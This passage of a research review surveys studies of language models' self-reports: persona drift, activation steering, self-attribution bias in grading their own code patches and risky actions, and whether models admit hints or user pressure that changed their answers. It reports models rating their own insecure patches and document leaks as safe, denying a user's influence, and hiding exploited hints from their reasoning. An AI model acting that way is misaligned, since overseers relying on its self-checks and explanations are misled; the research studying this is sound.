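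Leins and colleagues also tried to stop the decline with messages that only the role-playing model could see, each of which applied to its next reply. Repeating the full role description slowed the decline by 35–38%, and a short reminder to remember the role in the system prompt slowed it by 22–27%. Targeted correction, in which a separate model compared the latest observer ratings with the first ones, item by item, and wrote an instruction about whatever was missing, slowed it by 87%. The listener and the subject, school, hadn't changed, so the conversation evidently still allowed the model to show the symptoms. The 87% may overstate the method's effect, because the same raters supplied the targets for the corrections and scored the results. Still, the short reminder helped least, and it did what a self-check would do by sending the model back to its role description.

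### Coding sessions that change the answers

In the ADHD studies, a written description could keep the self-report from changing. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined what models say about themselves during ordinary work. They collected 57 real sessions, mostly programming, in which people had used Claude Code or Codex CLI, two tools that let a model edit files and run commands. At chosen points they copied the session, asked the copy one personal question and then discarded the copy, so that the question could not affect the rest of the session. As a control, they asked the same question after an equal length of meaningless filler text.

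A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 by how closely it kept to the reserved manner of a standard assistant. One model said it had no favourite programming language when asked after the filler text, which scored 3, but chose Python and gave reasons when asked after the coding session, which scored 0. Of the 23 models tested on one very long session, 17 scored on average at least 0.3 points lower on personal questions about coding after the real session than after filler.

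The kind of question made a large difference. Among six models that drifted, scores for answers to questions such as "Who are you?" and "What is your name?" fell by only 0.09 points. Scores fell by 0.42 for questions about preferences and by 0.63 for questions such as "Are we friends?" So a model in the middle of a coding session will usually still give its correct name, even if its answers about its tastes have changed considerably.

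Most of this change came early rather than building up gradually. In a session of more than 9,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers had already shifted at the first step, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's had shifted by step 25. Claude Opus 4.1's answers never shifted noticeably. Excerpts from unrelated sessions had about the same effect as the real session, so the cause was apparently the presence of real technical work in the text rather than any particular event.

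The size of the effect is uncertain. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge put the average shift for Claude Sonnet 5 at 0.17 points, but a panel of five judges put it at 0.04, and some of the judges found a shift in the opposite direction. Newer models differ widely, with the main judge finding a shift of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6. The scores measure manner, not accuracy. There is no outside measure of whether a model has a favourite programming language, so nobody can say which of its two answers is closer to the truth.

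Ding and colleagues reversed the change by inserting a short exchange that described the model as an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences and no opinions about its relationship with the user. The exchange also included an example of a correctly formatted command. The answers then returned almost to the top score in nearly all the models, whereas an exchange with the same structure but no such description had much less effect. In effect, the researchers had supplied the answers. Both this and the ADHD results fit the idea that a self-report stays the same while something specifies it, whether a role description or post-training ("My name is Claude"), and otherwise shifts with the surrounding text. Neither group tested that generalisation directly, but it would explain why some self-reports are so stable and others so changeable without assuming that any of them reflects the model's actual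 condition.

### Drift in the activations

A model's replies could stay the same while its activations changed. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in three open models. They had each model answer questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and also as the default assistant. They then subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the default assistant, the same arithmetic used for the probe for interest and boredom. The result is a direction called the *Assistant Axis*. The further a model's activations lie along it, the more they resemble those of the default assistant.

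Other models then played users with various backgrounds, in conversations of up to 15 turns. When the subject was coding or writing, the activations stayed within the assistant's normal range. In all three models, they moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The user's latest message predicted the position on the axis fairly well, accounting for 53–77% of the variation, but it predicted little of the change since the previous reply. The activations seem to depend more on the current subject than on where they were the turn before, so drift may result largely from changes of subject.

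This is compatible with the shifted answers after coding sessions, because Lu and colleagues measured activations while the model was helping with code, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the work to ask a personal question.

Directly changing a model's activations can change how it describes itself. Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B to act as a debugger and asked for its name. It replied that it was Qwen, a large language model. When they steered it away from the assistant end of the axis, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. The steering caused this self-report through the model's internal processing, but the report was false, so it was not introspection. A model could instead have detected the change and reported that something was off. Keeping the activations within the normal range, which does not depend on any self-report,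 cut harmful replies to role-based attacks by nearly 60% in two of the models without lowering their scores on tests of ability.

To find out whether a model can detect that it has drifted, researchers would have to read its position on the axis and question it at the same point. In the 15-turn conversations, Lu and colleagues took only the readings. Ding and colleagues came closer in a test on Qwen 3 32B. After a coding session, they steered the model back towards the assistant end and asked it the same personal questions about tastes and friendship. As the steering grew stronger, the reading on the axis recovered, but the answers did not return to the assistant's manner and if anything moved slightly further from it. The test covered only one model, steered at a single layer, with no separate check that the steered replies were still fluent. The researchers also never asked the model whether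 it had changed. Other studies have compared self-ratings with probes more directly for mood and interest.

### Trait questionnaires and behaviour

Users may care more about what a model will do next than about its inner state. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether personality questionnaires could predict a model's behaviour. They gave 12 models a standard questionnaire on five broad traits, such as agreeableness and extraversion, and another on self-control. Then they measured how the models behaved. For instance, they used a card game to test willingness to take risks, and they measured sycophancy by checking whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma once the user disagreed.

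Only about 24% of the links between the models' self-rated traits and their behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction predicted by studies of people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Instructing a model to be agreeable greatly raised its self-rated agreeableness but had no detectable effect on its sycophancy. Post-training made the models' self-descriptions more consistent and more humanlike, but not useful for predicting behaviour. One large Qwen model did better than chance, with 82% of its links in the expected direction.

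This was a hard test, because even in people, broad traits rarely correlate with a specific behaviour at more than about .20. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore added questions about the specific behaviour they would measure, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in the game. They ran each of 11 models about 54 times with different settings and checked whether its answers and its behaviour varied together. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation was .67 for honesty (measured by how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy), .47 for sycophancy and .22 for risk-taking. In people, stated intentions correlate with behaviour at about .47. The broad traits again did not predict behaviour.

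In a test of implicit bias, the more firmly a model said it intended to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its answers were (a correlation of −.59). Kocielnik and colleagues count this as a success for their theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same reversal. The stated intention is still information about the model, but a user who took it at face value would draw the wrong conclusion. The average correlation across the tasks also ranged from .75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a result for one model is weak evidence about another, even from the same company.

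The positive correlations have a simpler explanation than self-knowledge. The model's answers were still in the text when it began the task, and it may have acted consistently with them. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore also put the questions and the task in separate conversations. The correlation remained for implicit bias and honesty but collapsed for sycophancy. They argue that training largely fixes a model's implicit biases, so these hardly change between conversations, whereas sycophancy depends on what the user has just said. Giving the models detailed characters made their self-reports more consistent across conversations but did not make their behaviour match those reports.

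A model's answer in another conversation is least informative about sycophancy, the behaviour Brooks most needed to know about. The answer correlates better with the model's behaviour when the question is asked in the same conversation, possibly because the answer then influences later replies. A chatbot's promise to disagree when the user is wrong might therefore do some good as an instruction, even if it is a poor measure of how the chatbot has behaved so far.

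## Models grading what they have just done

Programmers often ask a coding model to check the code it has just written, and some systems use the model's verdict to decide whether an action goes ahead. These self-checks are easier to study than questions about engagement or intentions, because tests can show whether the code works. The evidence is also in the text, as it is when a model breaks a rule.

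In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI grade the same work at different places in a conversation. The models tended to rate work more favorably when it appeared as their own earlier output, a tendency the researchers call *self-attribution bias*.

### One patch in three places

In the main coding test, a model received the description of a fault in a real software project and the relevant files, then wrote a *patch*, a code change meant to fix it. Khullar and colleagues picked faults that a weaker model had failed to fix, so that plausible but wrong patches would be common. They ran the project's tests to check whether each patch worked, and asked the model to rate the patch's correctness out of 10.

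The model either wrote and rated the patch in a single reply, or rated it in its next reply after the user asked for a rating. For the baseline, a user presented the patch in a new conversation as a proposed fix, without saying who wrote it.

The researchers compared the settings using *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, the AUROC was 0.99, meaning that it put about one pair in 100 in the wrong order. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when GPT-5 rated the patches in the next turn, and to 0.89, or about 11 wrong pairs in 100, when it rated them in the same reply in which it wrote them. Claude Sonnet 4 also rated GPT-5's patches, and its AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the patches appeared as Claude's own output.

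An AUROC of 0.99 is remarkably high for judging code by reading it. In a forum discussion of *Self-Attribution Bias*, Gabriel Wu noted that almost all the models seemed to rate GPT-5's patches below those of GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, and wondered how well such ratings measure quality. The drop in AUROC between settings is therefore better evidence than the AUROC in any one setting. The drop comes from a single model's ratings, although the bias itself appeared in all ten models in at least some of the tests.

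### Why it matters which ratings rise

GPT-5's ratings of its failing patches rose much more than its ratings of the working ones. Suppose, for illustration, that two working patches would get 8 and 9 in a new conversation, and two failing ones 3 and 6. If the model added one point to every rating, the order would stay the same and the AUROC would still be 1. A developer who accepted patches rated 8 or more could raise the cutoff to 9 and accept the same patches. If the model instead added three points to the failing patches alone, they would get 6 and 9. One failing patch would then rank above one working patch and tie with the other, and the AUROC would fall to 0.63. No cutoff would accept both working patches and reject both failing ones.

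Part of the difference may come from the scale, since a patch already rated 9 can gain only one point. The practical result is the same whatever the cause, because a self-check is supposed to catch bad work.

Khullar and colleagues also had models rate the risk of insecure code and of harmful actions, such as sending confidential documents to outsiders. In one of these tests, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve an insecure patch. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 when the disclosure appeared as something it had just done. Such extreme reversals were uncommon, but reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, apparently an earlier version of the same work, gives a milder example, in which models rated clicking a phishing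 link as 20% less risky after the researchers had forced them to click it than when they judged the click in isolation.

### Authorship, position and reasoning

Khullar and colleagues tested whether a model goes easy on work because it believes the work is its own. They presented insecure patches in new conversations and either told the model that it had written the patch, told it that another model had, or named no author. For any given model, the average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other. Moving the patch from the user's message to the model's own side of the conversation, without mentioning authorship, had a much larger effect.

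The inflation also depends on whether the model actually wrote the patch. When the researchers placed one model's patch in another model's previous reply, the inflation was much smaller and often absent. It therefore doesn't arise simply because the follow-up question is gentler, since a gentler question would have raised the ratings of all patches alike. This can mislead developers, who often evaluate a grading model on a fixed set of examples written by other models or people. A grader may look nearly perfect on such a set in every setting and then do worse when it grades its own work.

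The pattern has exceptions. In some of the risk tests, models were lenient about actions they had not taken. Results were mixed when a ready-made essay appeared as the model's own. Claude 3.5 Haiku was on average 0.74 points more lenient about the essay's harmfulness, while Gemma 3 27B was 2.42 points harsher.

Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do when it rated the risk of code. More reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias, though the bias weakened in some cases with long reasoning. The researchers suggest that in those cases the exchange looks less like the model's own work, perhaps because the software removes the reasoning before the model gives its rating.

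### Possible causes

One possible explanation is a pull towards consistency with earlier turns. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice, supposedly from another model, and let it answer again. In some trials they left its first answer visible, and in others they replaced it with "xx". Averaged over all kinds of advice, the model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% of the time when it could not. The effect disappeared when the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from a different model.

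In a trivial task about which of two numbers was even, the researchers swapped the model's first answer for the wrong one, and it corrected the answer 74.5% of the time. It evidently reconsidered the question rather than just copying, but gave extra weight to the answer it appeared to have given. The same bias could make a model defend a patch it had written, though choosing between two answers is much simpler than grading code.

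Kumaran and colleagues also found the opposite fault, an overreaction to contrary advice. When the model could not see its first answer, such advice shifted its confidence 2.6 times as far as the advice's stated reliability justified. A model's reply is therefore a poor guide to whether it made a mistake, because the model may be too confident when a user asks neutrally whether its answer is right and may back down too easily when the user suggests it is wrong.

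Recognizing its own text could also make a model more lenient. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how widely a model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens while it processes a text. Five models each processed replies that all five had written, and each was most certain when the text was its own. Placing the text in the assistant's turn increased the certainty further. Very small models and the version of Llama 3.1 70B from before post-training were hardly more certain on their own text. G. and Lindsey trace part of the effect to activations that track how surprising each incoming token is, given the model's prediction.

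This would explain why telling a model "you wrote this" has so little effect, since it doesn't make a stranger's code any less surprising to the model. But recognition can't be sufficient by itself. A model also processes its own text with greater certainty when that text is in a user's message, yet Khullar and colleagues found hardly any leniency towards a model's own patches in new conversations. If recognition contributes, it seems to do so together with the text's position in the conversation. G. and Lindsey did not ask their models to rate anything, so the link between recognition and leniency remains a conjecture.

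The rest of the conversation may also affect the grade. If a model mistakes a date-handling bug for a rounding error, its explanation of the rounding error is still in the conversation when it grades its patch, and makes the patch look correct. A reader of the forum post asked how much of the bias comes from this lead-up, and how much from having the work in the conversation twice. Repetition alone is an unlikely explanation, because it should affect other models' patches as much as the model's own. The lead-up is harder to exclude, because it fits the model's own patch better than another model's. Placing a model's patch after the lead-up from a different attempt would help separate the two effects, but Khullar and colleagues did not try this and leave the mechanism to future work.

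### Self-preference and the self-correction blind spot

Self-attribution bias is easily confused with *self-preference*, a model's tendency to favour its own outputs or style when it chooses among alternatives. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that models rated their own texts above others that people judged equally good. The researchers also used further training to vary how well models recognised their own writing, and the preference grew with that ability.

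Much of the apparent self-preference may be guesswork. A model that can't solve a problem is also likely to judge solutions to it poorly, so it may pick its own wrong answer without favouring it for being its own. To control for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated four earlier studies, replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and checking whether the judge still voted for it. On average, such guesswork accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. Some models still showed a real preference for their own answers. On one set of open-ended tasks, it was absent in the three smallest Qwen 2.5 models but reached 12 percentage points in the largest.

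Their criticism does not apply to self-attribution bias, because Khullar and colleagues compared ratings of the same patch in different settings. The patch's style, difficulty and quality stayed the same, so neither the model's preference for its own style nor the difficulty of the problem can explain why the patch's rating changed.

The *self-correction blind spot* is more closely related. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. One model explained that the answer is 2 when a user claimed that 1 + 1 is 3, but ended its reply without correcting the claim when it was planted there. Tsui measures the blind spot as the percentage drop in the correction rate when the error is in the model's reply instead of the user's message. If a model corrects 80% of errors in users' messages but only 20% of the same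 errors in its own replies, the blind spot is 1 − 20/80, or 75%. The average across 14 models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%.

Tsui tested models on errors they had actually made and left uncorrected. When a user presented these errors, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. The rest may have been beyond the models' knowledge, so the 64.5% figure does not mean that models could fix that share of their actual mistakes.

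The blind spot in Tsui's test concerns whether a model corrects itself without being asked to check its work. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, but they still show self-attribution bias, so the two effects probably have at least partly different causes. Tsui still provides direct evidence that position matters. Steering two small models' activations towards the pattern for a user's text made them correct more of the errors in their own replies, though the text had not changed.

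### What a new conversation can fix

When a model checks itself inside a conversation, it reads the context that produced any fault, including its earlier reasoning, its confident summary and any misunderstanding. The same is true of the confession reports that some developers train models to write after a task. Wu concluded from Khullar's cross-model ratings that models go easier on themselves in these reports.

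Moving the work to a new conversation removes the earlier exchange and the appearance that the model wrote the work. Khullar and colleagues consider this a fairly easy way to avoid the bias. Anthropic's *Best practices* for Claude Code recommends the same for code review, because Claude "won't be biased toward code it just wrote". The guide also warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some, even when the work is sound. A new conversation does not protect against a leading question, as Allan Brooks found when he first consulted Gemini.

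The benefit is less clear when the task is to find specific errors. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation text, then had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported problems that were real, was 28.6% in a new conversation and 27.1% in the original one, a difference that could be due to chance. A second review in the original conversation scored 21.7%, reliably worse than a review in a new one.

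Song initially reported a clear advantage over a single review too, but withdrew that conclusion after finding that one run's records were unreliable. The experiment was also a weak test of self-attribution bias, because the errors were planted rather than Claude's own, and the bias is strongest on work that a model produced itself.

### What a new conversation cannot fix

The same weights still produce both the answer and the judgment of it. If a model wrongly treats a software function as returning a sorted list, it may write code that depends on this and approve the code in any number of new conversations. *Verification Mirage* (2026) looked for such shared errors in answers to questions about medical images. Every model tested was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself, even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each model was and how convincing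 its errors were.

A second look by the same model can still be useful. *VeriHarness* (2026) points out that a checker can concentrate on one claim, compare several attempts and look up evidence that the original attempt missed, but that shared blind spots can persist in claims the checker never examines. How much a second look adds depends on how carefully the model worked the first time. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), reviewing its own draft helped GPT-5.5 but added little for Claude Opus 4.7, which took more than twice as long on its first draft and may already have caught most of what a reviewer could find. Some reviews made the work worse, as when the model "tidied up" a boundary case that had been correct.

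*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether it helps to have a model with different weights do one of the reviews. One review by Claude in a new conversation and one by another company's model together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the combination did not significantly outperform two reviews by the best outside model, GPT-5.4, so the advantage may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from combining two models. A cheaper outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing in a new conversation. These results suggest that a second opinion is not much more useful merely because it comes from another company's model.

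Anthropic's guide recommends giving Claude tests to run and asking for their output instead of an assurance that the work is done, because running the code doesn't require a reviewer's opinion. Most conversations have no such test. When the transcript contains the answer to a question, such as whether a chatbot broke a rule, the next best option is to paste the transcript into a new conversation and ask about it neutrally. The transcript still includes the flattering or mistaken passages, but the model no longer reads them as its own words.

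The new conversation also lacks the activations from the original one. The model computes fresh ones from the pasted text, so it judges the answer as an outside reader would. That is an advantage when the evidence is in the text, as it was with the patches. But if a model has any internal information about what swayed its answer, it could use that information only in the original conversation.

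## Whether a model names what biased its answer

Researchers can test what swayed a model's answer by rerunning the conversation, which the model itself cannot do. They ask the model the same question twice, once as it stands and once with an added influence, such as a hint or the user's opinion. They keep the cases in which the answer changes to the one the influence supports, then check whether the model's explanation mentions the influence.

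### From a question to a score

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used this design with 498 multiple-choice exam questions. Suppose a model answers C to a chemistry question. The researcher picks a wrong option at random, say B, and adds a sentence before the question saying that a Stanford professor who is an expert in chemistry believes the answer is B. If the model now answers B, the case counts as influenced. If it gives any other answer, the researcher sets the case aside. Another model reads the reasoning in the influenced cases and judges whether it depends on the professor's opinion. As a hypothetical example, if the model switches to the hinted option on 40 of 100 questions and its reasoning credits the professor in 10 of those 40, the admission rate is 25%.

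Some of the 40 switches may be due to chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating single runs as decisive, because a model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. If a model would have answered B anyway, it is right not to attribute its answer to the professor, but the score still counts this as an omission. In *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), Zhou, Sang and colleagues reran each question four times without the hint. When a model had given the hinted answer, they counted the hint as influential if at most one rerun produced the same answer, and as not influential if at least three did. They dropped cases with exactly two.

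### Reasoning written before the answer

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young, they attributed an answer to an authority or arranged the prompt's examples so that the answers followed a positional pattern. The models' answers shifted, but their step-by-step reasoning did not mention the cause.

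In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before answering. Their study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used six kinds of hint: an authority's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, a visual pattern, an answer in the question's metadata, the answer a grading program expected, and an answer obtained without authorisation. Young reports that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Training that rewarded correct answers raised these rates only modestly before they levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints more, their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

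With the same six kinds of hint, Young found much higher rates of acknowledgement in 12 open models, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier figure. Young worded the hints more bluntly, counted more things as acknowledgement, and may have tested an updated version of the model. The rates also depend on the judge. The table compares Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts with those of a procedure that searched for keywords and left only the unclear cases to three other models. It omits the visual pattern hint, which gave the models no text to mention.

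| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to keywords and judges |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer in the metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Answer the grading program expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer from an unauthorised source | 79.4% | 88.4% |

When the hint was a professor's belief, the keyword search counted any mention of that belief, whereas Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. A model that writes "the professor says B, but let me work it out" and then reaches B has mentioned the hint without saying that it affected the answer.

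Users often cannot see this reasoning. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, therefore searched the reasoning and the visible answers separately for words related to the hint. Of 10,506 influenced cases, 55.4% had such words only in the reasoning, 32.4% had them in both places, and 11.8% had them in neither. None of the 819 influenced answers from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B contained such a word. Keywords are a crude measure, and longer texts have more chances to contain one. Nobody had asked the models to explain themselves in the visible answer, so leaving out the hint there isn't necessarily concealment.

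### Explanations requested afterwards

Reasoning written before an answer can help produce it, whereas an explanation requested afterwards cannot, and may not draw on whatever did. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined both in one experiment in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They asked three open models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning telling it to leave out an obvious choice, such as Einstein. Some of the inserted reasons were mild, for instance that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. Others were hateful, for instance that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. The obvious choice appeared in over 99% of ordinary lists but in only 7–44% of lists written after the insertion, so the reasoning affected the answer.

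The researchers then asked the models why they had not mentioned Einstein. Qwen3-235B gave the planted reason 71% of the time when that reason was mild and 18% when it was hateful. The figures were 35% and 5% for DeepSeek-R1, and 14% and 1% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Otherwise, the models tended to offer respectable reasons of their own, such as wanting to cover diverse fields.

These rates are probably somewhat too low, because the researchers apparently also put the question to models that had kept Einstein on the list. On the other hand, a model could easily guess some of the mild reasons without consulting its earlier reasoning, such as the link between Coca-Cola's marketing and unhealthy sugar consumption.

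Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, added a sentence to the question saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This made three small models choose that option 64–68 percentage points more often. Eftekharizadeh then asked, in a separate turn, "Why did you choose (X)? Because". Three of the four models tested credited the expert in at most 1.8% of their explanations, and the fourth in 6.4%.

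The models could have done better without introspection, because the expert's opinion was still in the conversation and a stranger reading it would have suspected that the opinion influenced the answer. But "Because", after an exam answer, usually introduces an argument for that answer. The models may have treated the question as a request to justify the choice rather than to say what caused it.

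### Asking directly about the influence

In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) gave 11 models exam questions with misleading hints, then asked them directly in the next turn whether they had noticed any hints and whether these had influenced their reasoning. The models' original reasoning had mentioned the hint in 20.7% of cases, but in the follow-up they confirmed noticing it 99.4% of the time. A model can notice a hint just by rereading the question, and the 99.4% figure includes cases in which the hint did not change the answer, so it doesn't show how often models admit to having been influenced.

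In another condition, Mehta told the models beforehand to look for hints and report them. Every reply to a question with a hint then counted as a report, but so did 68.2% of replies to questions without one. The instruction also lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and made the models follow hints more often, perhaps by drawing attention to them. The rate of false reports may be inflated because Mehta's program searched for words such as "hint" and "notice". Based on its published description, the program would have counted even "I notice no hints" as a report of a hint.

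*Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) describes a test specific to sycophancy. After a model changes its answer under pressure from a user, the researchers ask the model whether the user's message altered the answer, and why. Only that message could have prompted the change, so they call a reply that gives the message no role a *denial of influence*. If the first answer was right, a model's claim to have found an error in it contradicts the conversation, but if it was wrong, the model may really have found an error and only left out that the user's message prompted it to look.

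Zhou and colleagues measured admissions of this kind in 11 current and recent models. Their questions covered trivia and common misconceptions, and each included a user's remark such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." The models had to end every reply with a line that named any information they had received that the answer depended on, or said "none". In a false denial, this line omits a suggestion that changed the answer. In a false admission, it names a suggestion that did not change the answer. The table shows results for six of the models.

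| Model | Credited the user when the suggestion changed the answer | Credited the user when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 denied the user's influence in 90% of the cases in which the user's suggestion had swayed its answer. GPT-5 mini admitted the influence in most such cases, but it did so nearly as often when the suggestion had made no difference, so its admissions are almost useless as evidence. GPT-5.5 did best. It admitted the influence in 55% of the cases where the suggestion had swayed it and denied it in 77% of the cases where the suggestion had not, for an average of 66%. Guessing would average 50%.

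Even GPT-5.5 is usually wrong when it admits that a suggestion influenced its answer, because suggestions changed its answer in only 270 of roughly 3,400 cases. At the rates in the table, it made about 150 correct admissions and 700 false ones. Not all of the false ones are plain errors, since a suggestion may have strengthened an answer the model would have given anyway, which reruns cannot detect.

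The kind of source also makes a large difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro credited a user's suggestion in only 8% of the cases where it had changed the answer. It credited an answer key in the system prompt in 92% of such cases, and never when the key had not changed the answer. But it credited a neutral note in the system prompt almost every time, including in 96% of the cases where the note had changed nothing. A general ability to detect influence would be unlikely to produce such uneven results. The model seems to have different habits for different kinds of source, and its habit for answer keys happened to be accurate.

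### Reports of stable preferences

Models have done much better at describing preferences that govern many decisions. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five features, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave each feature a random weight from −100 to +100, and the character preferred the flat with the higher weighted sum. If Macbeth's weights were 80 for ceiling height and −50 for floor area, a flat with one more unit of each would score 30 points more than an otherwise identical flat. The training data included 50 choices for each character but not the weights.

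In new conversations, Plunkett and colleagues asked the models how heavily they were weighting each factor. The stated weights correlated with the weights revealed by the models' own choices at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o mini. The models could not have guessed the weights from common sense, because the weights were random, and the correlations were only .10 and −.01 for the original models, which had not been trained to use them. The researchers then trained the models on examples of correct reports, which raised the correlations to .74 and .75 for characters outside those examples. This training also improved reports of preferences that the researchers had not instilled, from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o mini.

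This is good evidence that a model can describe what drives its choices without seeing the choices. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that it is introspection, because learning to choose in a certain way may also have taught the models to describe it. The improvement on existing preferences is harder to interpret. Those preferences came from general ideas about, say, which cereal Jean Valjean would like, and an outsider with the same ideas might describe the preferences equally well.

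This task may be easier than saying what swayed a single answer. Training builds a preference into the model, so it is still there in the conversation in which someone asks about it. To tell whether a professor's remark changed one answer, however, the model has only whatever traces the remark left in that conversation. The researchers also averaged ten reports and compared them with a pattern estimated from 50 choices, which evens out random errors. But stability alone can't be enough, because Blandfort and Pawar also asked models about general tendencies and found only a weak correlation between the models' reports and their behaviour.

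Explanations of single decisions can also be informative when nobody has planted a hint. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models make decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain them. Five other models predicted each model's decision about a similar patient, with and without reading the explanation. The score is the increase in accuracy from reading the explanation, as a share of the largest increase possible. For example, an increase from 70% to 79% is 9 of a possible 30 points, a score of 30%. Scores ranged from 11% to 37%, and a model's own explanations helped more than those of other models that had made the same decision.

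But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle against taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, so that going straight on would kill the women, it chose to swerve.

These results do not conflict with the planted-hint experiments. A patient's age or chest pain is a proper reason for a diagnosis, so a model that uses it has no cause to leave it out. But a model may have cause to leave out a hint planted in an exam question, because the hint is not a proper reason for an answer.

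### Whether "not mentioned" means "not known"

A model may omit an influence because it has no information about it, or because it learned in training which reasons are acceptable to give. Hao and colleagues' experiment supports the second explanation, at least in part. The mild and hateful reasons appeared in the same place in the reasoning, so it is unclear why the model would have had less access to the hateful ones. Guessing explains some of the gap, but probably not all of a difference as large as 71% to 18%.

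Young's keyword counts fit the same explanation. When a professor's opinion had swayed the answer, both the reasoning and the visible answer mentioned it in 58.8% of cases. When the unauthorised answer had done so, only the reasoning mentioned it in 62.7% of cases. A professor is a more respectable source to cite to a user than a stolen answer key. But helpful influences can also go unmentioned. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The helpful hints may not have seemed worth reporting.

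Zhou and colleagues showed this more directly by training a model to acknowledge in its reasoning when a suggestion had influenced its answer. After training, the model's reasoning distinguished influential suggestions from the others with an average accuracy of 74%. Accuracy in the closing line of the same replies stayed at 50%, no better than guessing, so that line was missing information the model had just written down.

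Mentioning a hint is still easier than knowing that it changed the answer. This is hardest to judge when the answer agrees with the user's suggestion, because the model might have reached it either way. In these cases, frontier models not trained for this task scored only 50–66%. Zhou and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B on closing lines corrected to match the reruns, and its accuracy in these cases rose from 49% to 77%. It may have learned to judge by how well it knew the subject, since it made more errors where its knowledge was uncertain. Asking the untrained model whether it knew the answer worked less well. Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the model introspects, and an outsider who knew which questions it found hard might have done as well.

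An account can also be accurate but incomplete. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. For example, a professor's opinion might make a model look for arguments for B, and those arguments might then lead it to choose B. Reasoning that contained only the arguments would describe the last step correctly but leave out the opinion that prompted the search.

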